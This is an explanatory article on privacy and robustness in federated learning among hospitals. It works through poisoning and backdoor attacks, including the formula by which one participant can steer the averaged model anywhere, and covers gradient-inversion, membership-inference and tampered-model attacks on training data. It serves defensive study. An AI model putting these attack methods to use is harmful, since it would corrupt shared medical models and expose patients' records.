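# Privacy-preserving collaborative learning with untrusted participants: how privacy and robustness conflict in health and safety-critical uses

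## How several parties train one model without pooling their data

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that several parties hold, without moving the data to one place. The model contains a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little until the model makes fewer mistakes on examples with known answers. Developers usually gather these examples in one data centre first. In federated learning, each party, or participant, instead trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the parameters, called an update, to a central server, the coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends it to the participants, and the cycle repeats.

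The name "federated learning" comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, which hold text and photographs that a keyboard or photo app could learn from, but that their owners may well not want copied to a company's servers. The goal of learning from data without exposing it is older. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, trace it to the early 1980s, when cryptographers began to develop ways of computing on encrypted data.

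Hospitals have reason to train models together without pooling their records, because European law treats medical records as a special category of data and one hospital may see too few patients with a given disease to train anything useful. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) gives the example of brain tumours. The disease and the ways of preparing and staining tissue vary so much that no single site had enough data, and federated learning let several sites train a model without moving their records. Avent and colleagues list other proposals from drug discovery, reinsurance and manufacturing.

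### One round of federated averaging

An invented example makes the procedure concrete. Twenty hospitals want a model that reads diagnostic images. Each has 1,000 labelled images, so there are 20,000 in all, and the model has 1,000,000 parameters. The images may not leave the hospitals. The hospitals use federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced and that is still the most widely used way of combining updates, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. One round goes like this:

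1. The coordinator chooses the participants for the round. With only 20 hospitals it chooses all of them.
2. It sends them the current model, all 1,000,000 numbers, along with the training instructions.
3. Each hospital trains the model on its own images. It takes a small batch, say 50 images, and computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the direction and steepness in which the error rises. It then moves every parameter slightly the other way. Twenty batches make one pass through the 1,000 images, and five passes make 100 such steps.
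4. Each hospital subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update, again 1,000,000 numbers, and the hospital sends it to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator averages the 20 updates and adds the average to the old model. The next round starts from the result.

The average gives more weight to participants with more data. If u₁ is the first hospital's update, n₁ its number of images, and n the number of images in the whole project, then

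new model = old model + (n₁/n)·u₁ + (n₂/n)·u₂ + … + (n₂₀/n)·u₂₀

Here every hospital has 1,000 images out of 20,000, so every weight is 1/20. (In the original algorithm participants return their whole retrained models and the coordinator averages those. The weights add up to one, so the result is the same.)

Averaging separately trained models doesn't always give a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. The average of the two networks was bad when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full set of digits than either network alone. In federated learning, participants always start a round from the same parameters because step 2 gives them all the same model.

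The many local steps in step 3 reduce communication, which is the scarce resource when the participants are phones. In the same digit experiments, with the digits shuffled evenly among 100 simulated participants, a larger network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each chosen participant computed one gradient per round. It needed 20 when each made five local passes in batches of ten. When most participants held only two of the ten digits, the same change reduced the count only from 483 rounds to 229. The difference between honest participants' data, and so between their updates, is called heterogeneity. It is high among real hospitals, since their patients and scanners differ, and it makes an unusual but honest update hard to tell from a harmful one.

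### Institutions and phones

Two quite different kinds of project go under the same name. Researchers call them cross-silo (a few institutions) and cross-device (very many phones or other gadgets). Avent and colleagues give typical figures for both:

| | Institutions | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Taking part in one round | usually all | a sample of 50 to 5,000 |
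| Rounds that one participant joins | potentially every one | probably one in the whole training run |
| Coordinator can address a participant by name | yes | no |
| Participants that drop out during a round | relatively few | 5% or more |

Training a model across phones may take 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days and involve 100,000 to 10 million phones in total. The coordinator picks them at random from those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.

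These differences affect what a malicious participant can do. An attacker who controls one phone among hundreds of millions will probably get at most one chance to send something harmful, and never sees the result. An attacker who controls one hospital takes part in every round, so they receive each new version of the model, can check what their last message did, and can adjust the next one. Avent and colleagues say that an attacker with one participant may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous impact among institutions.

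Most practical experience with collaborative training comes from phones. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of people who work on institutional projects, notes that the most prominent production systems run on devices and that the institutional setting has received less attention. Reassuring results from phones therefore need checking before anyone applies them to a group of 20 hospitals.

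### Two goals and two kinds of adversary

The designers of such a project want both privacy and robustness. Privacy means that nobody learns a participant's records, including the coordinator, other participants and users of the finished model. Robustness means that a minority of bad participants cannot ruin the model. Keeping the data at home protects privacy only partly, because an update can reveal some of the records used to compute it. The European Union briefing warns against assuming that updates are anonymous data. Keeping the data at home, if anything, makes robustness harder to achieve, because the coordinator can no longer inspect the training examples.

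Discussions of privacy usually assume an honest-but-curious adversary, which follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn private data from what it receives. An honest-but-curious coordinator averages the updates as promised, but keeps copies and tries to work out what the patients' images looked like. A hospital can be honest-but-curious too, but it sees only the successive versions of the model, not the other hospitals' updates.

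Robustness concerns dishonest participants, which may send anything. Papers call them Byzantine, a term from older work on computer networks whose parts fail in arbitrary ways. The definition of "dishonest" covers faults as well as malice. For example, a hospital whose software inverts the pixels of every image before training will unknowingly send bad updates, and the coordinator has no direct way of noticing because it never sees the images. In the invented project, 2 of the 20 hospitals are dishonest, and the coordinator does not know which.

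Poisoning is the corruption of a model during training. A dishonest participant can tamper with its data, for instance by swapping the labels "tumour" and "no tumour", and then train as instructed. It can also skip the training and write arbitrary numbers into its update. Avent and colleagues point out that the first method is a special case of the second, since tampered data affect the shared model only through the resulting update. A defence against arbitrary updates therefore also covers tampered data. Avent and colleagues also suspect that writing the update directly is strictly more powerful, but they knew of no formal proof.

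The damage takes two main forms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), describes availability poisoning as an attack that degrades the model on all inputs alike. It is usually easy to detect because overall accuracy falls. A backdoor is harder to detect because the planted error appears only on chosen inputs, typically ones that contain a particular pattern or trigger, while overall accuracy stays high. A backdoored diagnostic model might read every image well except those with a small bright square in one corner, which it reports as healthy. The trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the input. Avent and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a model classify all green cars as birds, and the medical counterpart would be a model that fails on images from one make of scanner. A test on ordinary images will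 miss the bright-square backdoor, and it will also miss the scanner backdoor if the test set has few images from that scanner.

### Why one participant can move an average anywhere

The average in step 5 has no robustness whatever. Follow a single parameter through one round. Suppose 19 of the hospitals send +1 for it, and the twentieth wants the average to come out at −5. An average of −5 over 20 hospitals requires a total of −100. The others contribute +19, so the twentieth sends −119:

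(19 × 1 − 119) / 20 = −100 / 20 = −5

The same subtraction works for any target. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Call the weights λ₁ to λₙ, the honest updates V₁ to Vₙ₋₁, and the attacker's target U. The attacker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − λ₂V₂ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

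and the combined result is exactly U. With equal weights of 1/n the formula becomes Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁), which gives the −119 above. U and the V's can be single numbers or whole lists of 1,000,000, so one hospital can dictate every parameter of the model at once. The coordinator could of course set λₙ to zero, but for that, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, it needs some means of detecting which participant is the bad one.

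The proof assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else sends. A real hospital would not know this, but a rough estimate is enough for most malicious purposes. Suppose the attacker knows only that the honest hospitals' average lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and sends −119. The result then falls between −5.475 and −4.525. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model can send a very large number without knowing anything about the other values.

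Two dishonest hospitals can also bring the average to −5 together, if each sends −59 while the 18 honest ones send +1. Weighting by number of records can help an attacker too, if the coordinator doesn't check how much data participants claim to have. A hospital that claims 20,000 images instead of its real 1,000 raises its weight from 1/20 to 20/39, and can then bring the average to −5 alone by sending −10.7.

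Anyone who saw all 20 numbers would notice −119 at once. Using the median, the middle value of the list, would also work, because it is still +1. But suppose the coordinator protects privacy with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the total of the updates. The coordinator then sees only −100. Twenty honest hospitals that each sent −5 would produce the same total, so the coordinator cannot tell the two cases apart.

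Robustness requires comparing individual updates, which must stay hidden for privacy. *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) illustrates the conflict with a census that is meant to find a population's average income while keeping each person's income private and withstanding false reports. For privacy, people can add random noise to their figures before reporting them, as in differential privacy, but this introduces some error into the result. For robustness, the census office can take the median of the reports, which limits the effect of a few absurd figures but is far from the average when incomes are very unequal. Doing both compounds the errors. The noise largely cancels out in an average, but according to the paper, the median does not dampen it in the same way, even in a large population. Alternatively, people could encrypt their incomes with a scheme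 that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The office could then compute the average efficiently and without added noise, but the result would include every false report. Computing a median under the same encryption is possible but slow, especially when each participant reports a million numbers instead of one income.

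## Deciding which parties not to trust

Every protection in a joint training project works against some parties and depends on the good behaviour of others. For example, encrypting the connection between a hospital and the coordinator prevents eavesdroppers from reading what the hospital sends, but the coordinator can still read it. Designers therefore start by writing a threat model, which lists the parties they distrust and what they expect each one to attempt.

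### Writing a threat model

The 20 hospitals of the invented project could write theirs in six steps:

1. List everyone who touches the data, the updates or the model. That means the participants, the coordinator, the people who will use the finished model, and often the supplier of the training software.
2. Decide for each of them whether they may be curious, dishonest or merely faulty.
3. Note what a dishonest party would know and how often it could act.
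4. Decide who might collude, that is, pool what they know or agree on what they send.
5. Set the number of dishonest participants that the project must survive.
6. Write down the dangers that the technical design will not cover, and who will deal with them instead, for example through contracts or audits.

Step 2 might produce a table like this:

| | Curious | Dishonest | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
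| Hospital | compares successive models to learn about other hospitals' patients | sends a harmful update, or claims more images than it has | trains on wrong labels |
| Coordinator | keeps the updates and tries to reconstruct images from them | replaces the model, or leaves out some hospitals' updates | loses updates or combines the wrong versions |
| Outside user | queries the model to find out whether a certain patient's scan was among the training images | submits images that contain a backdoor's trigger | uses the model on patients unlike those in the training data |

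A dishonest participant can do harm before training begins. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), a stage-by-stage survey, notes that such a participant may exaggerate its capabilities to get chosen.

For step 3, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) usefully distinguishes attackers by whether they can only tamper with records or can rewrite the update itself, whether they see no version of the model or every version, and whether they act once before training starts or adapt from round to round. A clerk who mislabels scans on purpose is the weaker kind of attacker in all three respects, and an intruder who controls a hospital's training server is the stronger kind.

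### What the answers allow

If all 20 hospitals trust the coordinator to see their updates, it can combine them using the median, which removes most of the conflict between privacy and robustness. The conflict remains if the hospitals think the coordinator may try to infer private data from the updates, because they then have to hide the updates from it.

A second server makes the problem easier, provided that the two operators never pool what they receive. *DP2Guard* (2025), a proposed design for networked industrial devices, assumes that the servers don't collude, but allows both to be curious and up to half of the participants to be malicious. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) accept that several non-colluding servers allow more efficient protections, but they think the necessary trust is hard to arrange in practice and build their own system for a single server. Hospitals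 may find it easier to arrange than a phone company would, since a university and a health ministry could run one server each. The two operators would have to be independent in practice, which would rule out sharing an IT contractor.

A dishonest coordinator is much harder to handle, because filtering the hospitals' updates achieves little if the coordinator can replace the model itself. *DP2Guard* and *VFEFL* (2025) both avoid the problem by assuming that their servers follow the protocol. In *VFEFL*, participants encrypt their models and prove that they did so correctly.

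No encryption can keep a participant's update private if all the other participants collude. Suppose 19 of 20 hospitals do so. Every participant receives the new model, so the colluders can subtract the old one to get the average update. If the average for one parameter is 0.5, the 20 updates add up to 10. If the colluders' own updates add up to 12, the remaining hospital must have sent −2. When two hospitals are outside the group, the colluders learn only the sum of those two hospitals' updates, which is presumably why *VFEFL* requires at least two honest participants.

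"Malicious" means different things in different papers, so anyone judging a design should check the definition. *FedPoP* (2025) describes a way for participants to prove later that they helped to train a model. It offers security against malicious participants, meaning those who impersonate others or falsely claim to have taken part. It assumes that nobody poisons the model and declares poisoning out of scope. In *VFEFL*, a malicious participant may send harmful parameters, and may also send wrongly encrypted ones so that decryption fails. Plain federated averaging is not vulnerable to decryption failure, because there is nothing to decrypt.

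Faults should be listed separately in the threat model. A hospital with wrong labels has a valid identity, runs the right software and can truthfully prove that it computed its update from its own images, so checks of identity or correct computation will not detect the error.

The hospitals in the example agree that a university will run the coordinator, which they assume may be curious but will follow the protocol. They also assume that up to two hospitals may be dishonest or faulty, and that these may collude with each other but not with the coordinator. The other 18 may be curious. Outside users may query the finished model as often as they like.

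### Whom real health projects trusted

In 2020, 20 institutions on four continents trained a model called EXAM. It uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory values to predict how much oxygen a patient arriving with COVID-19 symptoms will need 24 and 72 hours later. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, report that the sites contributed 16,148 cases and that NVIDIA, the chip maker, organised and coordinated the study. The sites encrypted their connections to a central server, which combined the updates by federated averaging. The encryption kept outsiders from reading the updates in transit, but the server could read every one.

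The EXAM team also tried sending only the largest 25% of the changes in each update, and accuracy stayed comparable. Dayan and colleagues group this with differential privacy techniques, but leaving out small changes adds no noise and does not guarantee differential privacy. Each site's ethics review covered the use of its patients' data. The averaging rule did not limit the effect of a bad update, so the project relied on its members' good faith and competence to avoid one.

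A larger federation, FeTS, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, on magnetic resonance scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) gives its size as 71 sites and 6,314 patients. It had fewer than 71 participants in the sense used here, because 49 sites trained on their own data, one extra node held the public data of 16 others, and 6 sites stayed out of the training so that their patients could serve as a test.

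The FeTS server was behind a firewall at the University of Pennsylvania. The team encrypted the connections and ran the averaging inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of an Intel processor meant to stop even the server's owner from reading the updates or altering the calculation. Hospitals that did not trust the university could therefore rely on Intel's hardware instead. The server again combined the updates using a plain weighted average.

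FeTS had no comparable safeguard against its own participants. Pati and colleagues list poisoned updates among the remaining threats, but describe the project as "a collaborative network of trusted sites" that authenticated one another through personal communication. The hospitals examined the coordinator's honesty much more closely than the coordinator examined theirs. Hospital security officers interviewed the organisers, and hospital security teams had access to the platform's source code.

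Two projects running in 2026 divide the roles differently. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported in September that seven hospitals in seven countries were testing DataTools4Heart on real clinical data. The platform trains models for heart research across the hospitals while the records stay in place, and it uses language tools to extract information from clinical notes. One component produces artificial patient data under differential privacy. Karim Lekadir of the University of Barcelona coordinates the project, though that does not necessarily mean he runs the server.

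Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, which the Terry Fox Research Institute leads, shares less data with its central hub. According to the platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (October 2026), the hub checks users' identities and permissions and receives only summaries such as table names, record counts and date ranges. Each hospital runs its own node, where automated tools look for names, health numbers and dates of birth. Each hospital also decides through its own approval process whether a researcher may bring an analysis or a model to its data.

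Letting an outside researcher write the training code adds that researcher to the threat model. A dishonest researcher could write code that copies patient details into the model update, so a hospital has to approve the code as well as the researcher.

Available federated learning software has the same bias towards privacy. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the features of 14 platforms from companies and universities. All 14 offered at least one privacy technique, but only three offered a rule for resisting poisoned updates.

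Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk among banks and hospitals, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. A contract gives a hospital reason to behave well and to spend money on security, but the hospital can still break it unknowingly if an intruder takes over its server or its labels are wrong. Enforcing the contract also requires finding out which hospital sent the bad update, and hiding the updates prevents this.

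### Honest faults

In FeTS, one hospital, Site 48, had trained on wrongly drawn tumour outlines. The organisers monitored the shared model's accuracy during training and corrected errors that clearly lowered it, but Site 48's errors were too subtle to detect this way. The team found them only after training had ended, when it looked for hospitals where the model scored unusually low on the hospital's own test cases.

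Pati and colleagues found no sign that Site 48 had harmed the shared model, but this is weak evidence for their claim that federated learning is robust to poor data. Site 48 had only 46 cases, less than 1% of the training data, and they suggest that its small size explains the lack of damage. They also say that nobody knows how much better the model would have been without the bad data. A hospital in the invented project carries 5% of the weight, about six times Site 48's share. The method that exposed Site 48 also relied on the site reporting its scores honestly, and a malicious site could have reported good ones.

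Scanners cause a less obvious kind of fault. The FeTS hospitals used machines from five or more manufacturers with magnets of different strengths, so the organisers gave everyone the same software to bring the scans into a common form. In EXAM, the brightness of the X-rays varied widely with the equipment and imaging protocol, but the team did not harmonise the data closely. If one hospital's X-ray machine drifts out of calibration and its images come out too dark, the resulting update may look much like one from a hospital with an unusual but working machine. A filter strict enough to remove the faulty update may also remove the other one, and the model will then learn less about that hospital's patients.

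The best place to catch such faults is inside the hospital, where someone can still look at the images. The DataTools4Heart team, for example, adapted the software that loads hospital records to find inconsistencies and coding errors earlier, and is comparing several ways of handling missing values. FeTS gave its hospitals an illustrated manual for drawing tumour outlines, and 96% of the participating sites that answered a survey called the documentation on preparing data essential.

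Some faults affect every site at once. EXAM's labels recorded how much oxygen patients received, on the assumption that this was how much they needed. Dayan and colleagues warn that early in the pandemic many patients received high-flow oxygen as a precaution. If most hospitals did this, the typical update contains the error too, and a median cannot help, because robust aggregation protects only against a minority that differs from the rest.

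### How many dishonest participants to plan for

The best-known estimates of how many participants could be compromised are for phones. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of participants if it only tampers with data, and at most 0.01% if it rewrites updates. They based these figures on surveys and discussions among experts, not on a count of attacks.

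Their main argument was that such attacks would cost too much. Many earlier papers on attacks assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of participants, which for a keyboard app with a billion installations means 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost $6.25 billion, and the attacker would still have to break into each phone. Even 0.01% of participants would mean 100,000 phones, at $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and could earn more by using the same access for bank fraud.

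Later work has not settled on what share of participants an attacker can control. Lycklama and colleagues assume fewer than 5% of the participants in a round. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a cheaper method than breaking into real participants, which is to enrol invented ones. It estimates that a fake participant costs about $1 and a compromised one about $100. In a simulated project with about 3,400 participants, an attacker who wants a 5% share would pay $17,000 for 170 compromised participants but only $179 for 179 fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded fake participants, arguing that a company that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it starts federated learning. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well the coordinator checks who joins.

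Chen and colleagues, writing in March 2026 about phones and similar devices, recommend tests with 1% to 10% malicious participants, at least ten times the 2021 estimates. They too think that most research exaggerates the danger, because the coordinator selects participants at random. If it picks 10 of 100 participants each round, an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four among those picked. A given participant has a 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, chance of being picked five times in a row.

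None of this applies to a project with 20 hospitals. The hospitals take part in every round, so random selection gives them no protection. The phone estimates are also too low to be useful here, because even one bad hospital would be 5% of the project, 500 times the 0.01% estimate. Fake participants, however, are hardly a concern if the organisers know every hospital.

Hospitals should plan for a number of bad sites rather than a percentage. Suppose each of the 20 has the same chance of a breach or a serious data fault at some point in the project, independently of the others. The binomial formula then gives these probabilities:

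| Chance for each hospital | At least one bad site | At least two | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 32% |

The rates in the left column are invented, and a real project would have to estimate its own from past breaches and data audits. At a rate of 5%, planning for two bad sites leaves an 8% risk of having more. Planning for more is safer but discards more honest data. For example, the trimmed mean, one robust rule, drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. It discards 4 of the 20 values if the hospitals plan for two bad sites, and 12 if they plan for six. No robust rule of this kind can work once half of the sites are bad.

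The calculation also assumes that hospitals fail independently. *XFED* (2026) argues that attackers cannot sustain collusion in real projects, especially among institutions. This claim supports the paper's case for its own attack, which needs no collusion, but it is plausible for unconnected hospitals. However, five of the 20 EXAM sites belonged to one Boston hospital group, Mass General Brigham. If those five shared a login system or a data pipeline, a single breach or programming error could have affected a quarter of the participants without any collusion.

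Counting hospitals can also understate the danger because federated averaging gives more weight to larger sites. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021) lists the number of cases at each site, which ranges from 24 to 2,994. With all 20 sites taking part, the largest had 18.5% of the weight, the three largest together had 53%, and the smallest had 0.15%. A designer can give all sites equal weight or cap the weight of the largest, but this loses some accuracy if the large sites also have the best data.

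The share of dishonest participants also rises when honest ones drop out. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that institutions do not drop out. But *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021), an early report on EXAM, mentions that slow or interrupted connections sometimes kept a site's update out of a round. If four honest hospitals drop out of the invented project, the two dishonest ones make up 2 of 16, or 12.5%, instead of 10%.

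## Deciding whether the coordinator may see each update

The simplest way to protect a shared model from dishonest hospitals is to let the coordinator read every update. It can then take the median of the updates instead of the average, look for outliers, and call a hospital whose updates look wrong. However, the coordinator may also learn something about the hospitals' patients. How much it can learn depends on how many images and training steps go into one update, and on whether the coordinator only reads the updates or also tampers with the model it sends out.

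### Why an update carries information about the records

Training adjusts each parameter according to the errors the model makes on particular records, so the adjustments depend on those records. In a very simple model they give a record away completely. Suppose the model takes in three numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

If δ is the rate at which the error changes as z changes, then by the chain rule the gradient is δx₁ for the first weight, δx₂ for the second, δx₃ for the third, and δ for the bias. Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives that weight's input, since δx₁/δ = x₁.

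If the record is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and δ is −0.4, the weight gradients are −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20, and the bias gradient is −0.4. A coordinator that sees only these four numbers can recover the record by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. A participant that takes one training step sends the gradient times a fixed step size, which cancels out in the division.

The division no longer recovers the first record when the participant averages its gradient with that of a second. If the second record is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), with a δ of −0.1, the same division gives (0.32, 0.74, 0.46). This is a blend of 80% of the first record and 20% of the second, and the coordinator cannot separate them.

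Labels leak more easily than images, and in a hospital the label is often the diagnosis. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the gradient for a single record always reveals its label if the model is a standard classifier. In the last layer, the gradient for each label's bias is that label's predicted probability, minus 1 if the label is correct, so only the correct label has a negative gradient. If a scan shows a tumour and the model gives "tumour" a 70% probability and "no tumour" 30%, the gradients are −0.3 and +0.3. When a gradient is computed from many records, the signs no longer identify anyone's diagnosis, but some attacks can still estimate how many records carry each label. A coordinator might learn, for example, that 300 of a hospital's 1,000 images show tumours.

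### Reconstructing images by trial and error

On a deep network, where simple division does not work, a coordinator can search for an image that fits the gradient. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced this method. The coordinator has the model because it sent it out. It starts with an image of random noise and computes the gradient that this image would have produced. It then changes the pixels slightly to bring that gradient closer to the one it received, and repeats this thousands of times. Zhu and colleagues recovered images pixel by pixel and texts word by word, at a time when most people thought gradients were safe to share.

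Later attacks worked on larger images, often with extra help. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) pointed out that some of the strongest assumed that the attacker knew the labels and the batch normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of these figures, and participants often send the averages along with their updates. At the usual setting, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's own figure. The coordinator has both averages, so after a single training step it can compute

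batch mean = 10 × new average − 9 × old average

and look for images that match it. Hospitals can prevent this by keeping the averages at home, as the 2021 paper recommends. It also warns that batches of fewer than 32 images are not safe.

Large batches are hard to reconstruct because their images contain more numbers than the update does. An update in the 20-hospital project contains 1,000,000 numbers. If the images are greyscale and measure 224 by 224 pixels, each contains 50,176 numbers, so 20 images contain slightly more than the update. A batch of 50 contains 2.5 million, and all 1,000 images contain 50 million. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoK* that whenever the images contain more numbers than the gradient, at least one other set of images produces exactly the same gradient, so even a perfect search could not tell which set was real.

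But the proof doesn't guarantee privacy. The false set may look almost the same as the real one, and an attacker who knows what chest X-rays look like can rule out many false sets. The proof also covers only one gradient, while the coordinator receives a new update from the same images every round.

### What the attacks achieve under realistic conditions

Several local training steps make the search harder because the coordinator sees only their combined effect. Du and colleagues attacked participants that held four or eight small colour photographs and trained on all of them at every step. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. They consider a reconstruction that scores above 0.1 unrecognisable.

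| Local steps before sending | Four photographs | Eight photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

Each hospital in the invented project takes 100 steps on 1,000 much larger images. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that ordinary federated averaging resists this kind of attack. They derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size, so going from one image to 50 raises the bound about sevenfold. The derivation assumes that the reconstruction search has a single minimum, which is not true for real networks, so the figure is only a rough guide.

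In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked five modern image classifiers at normal resolution under the easiest conditions for the attacker, with one image, one step and known labels. Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable. The attack recovered coarse shapes and colours from it, but adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise.

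These results are less reassuring for hospitals than they look. Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image in each setting, and five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software. They also say that their conclusions do not cover common medical set-ups, which often use small networks and low resolutions like those they found vulnerable. Minor design choices mattered a great deal. In ResNet-18, an older network, they could partly reconstruct images from batches of 16 when normalisation came before each convolution (the network's filtering step), but not when it came after. The hospitals' model has 1,000,000 parameters, far fewer than any of the five modern classifiers, so the hospitals would have to test it themselves.

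Two studies tested gradient inversion attacks on medical images. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, simulated nine hospitals training a chest X-ray classifier. Eight of them had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single image, which was the only one that leaked. For the other eight, the attack started from an average of public X-rays, and its reconstructions resembled the real X-rays less than that average did. The authors all work at NVIDIA, which makes federated learning software, but their design favoured the attacker, since real hospitals have more images and use larger batches.

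The ninth hospital's image became clearer in later rounds, whereas Du and colleagues found that attacks worked only early in training. Hospitals therefore can't assume that any stage of training is safe. The result also suggests that small sites, such as the one in EXAM with 24 cases, are the most exposed.

In the more recent study, *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked their model that turns a magnetic resonance scan of the head into an artificial CT scan. Radiotherapists can use the artificial scan to plan treatment without exposing the patient to more radiation. The data came from 102 patients at five centres. Four centres trained the model over 20 rounds, and the fifth was used only for testing. For the reconstruction attack, the team cut the batch from eight image slices to one and ran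 the search for 30,000 steps. The attack recovered the rough outline of a head but no identifiable detail. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructions scored about 0.16.

### Membership inference

An attacker may try only to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This attack, called membership inference, is easier than reconstructing the data because the attacker already has the record and needs only a yes or no answer.

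Raggio and colleagues ran such an attack from the coordinator's position. The coordinator takes a scan it already holds, computes the gradient that the scan would produce, and measures how closely the direction of this gradient matches each centre's update. A centre that trained on the scan should match more closely than the others, whose scores give a baseline for chance similarity.

The attack succeeded at all four training centres, with AUC values between 0.92 and 0.99. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a scan from the training data higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team hid the individual updates with secure aggregation, the values fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. Raggio and colleagues call this near random, but 0.23 is far enough below 0.5 that an attacker who knew to reverse the ranking would do better than guessing. The centre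 with that value had only 15 patients, so the low result may be due to chance.

The high values probably overstate the danger to a larger project. Each centre trained on only about 10 to 20 patients, so each patient had a large effect on the update, whereas one image in the invented project is a thousandth of a hospital's data. The centres also used different scanners, and the attack may have partly recognised the scanner instead of the patient. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that attackers can exploit such differences between participants' data. But real hospitals differ in the same way, so a coordinator could still learn which hospital a scan came from.

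An attacker who holds a patient's scan already knows a good deal about that patient. Learning that the scan was in the training set may also reveal where the patient was treated, and if the set contains only people with a certain disease, it reveals the diagnosis too. But even an attack with a high AUC can produce mostly false matches. Suppose an attack correctly flags 90% of training scans and wrongly flags 10% of others. If a coordinator tries it on 10,000 scans, of which 100 were in the training data, the coordinator gets 90 correct matches and 990 false ones.

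### A coordinator that tampers with the model

A coordinator can carry out all the attacks described so far while following the protocol. A coordinator that alters the model before sending it out can do much more. Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, tested this kind of attack on a language model that six simulated participants trained on clinical texts.

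The attack reuses the division trick. The coordinator inserts an extra layer of 1,000 units near the start of the model. Each unit responds only to inputs above its threshold on some measure, such as brightness for images, and the thresholds rise from one unit to the next. The seventh unit's gradient sums the contributions of all inputs above the seventh threshold, and the eighth unit's gradient does the same for the eighth. Subtracting the eighth gradient from the seventh leaves only the contributions of inputs between the two thresholds. If only one input falls there, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers it, however many other records were in the batch.

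The attack recovered between 27% and 75% of text fragments exactly, depending on the texts and the batch size. Each fragment was 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). For discharge summaries, the attack recovered 65% to 70% of fragments with 64 in a batch and still recovered 27% to 29% with 256. The texts contained no direct identifiers. The participants used no protection, so the figures describe the worst case.

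A participant can catch this attack by inspecting the model. The extra layer added about 193,000 parameters to a model of 13.4 million, and counting the parameters would reveal it, but Parampottupadam and colleagues say that no production framework requires this check. The layer is much easier to notice when the data are images. For pictures of 50,176 pixels, it would need about 50 million weights, 50 times the size of the hospitals' entire model. Some attacks alter existing parameters instead of adding new ones. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical test of the parameters that participants can run before training, and concludes that with such checks these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems.

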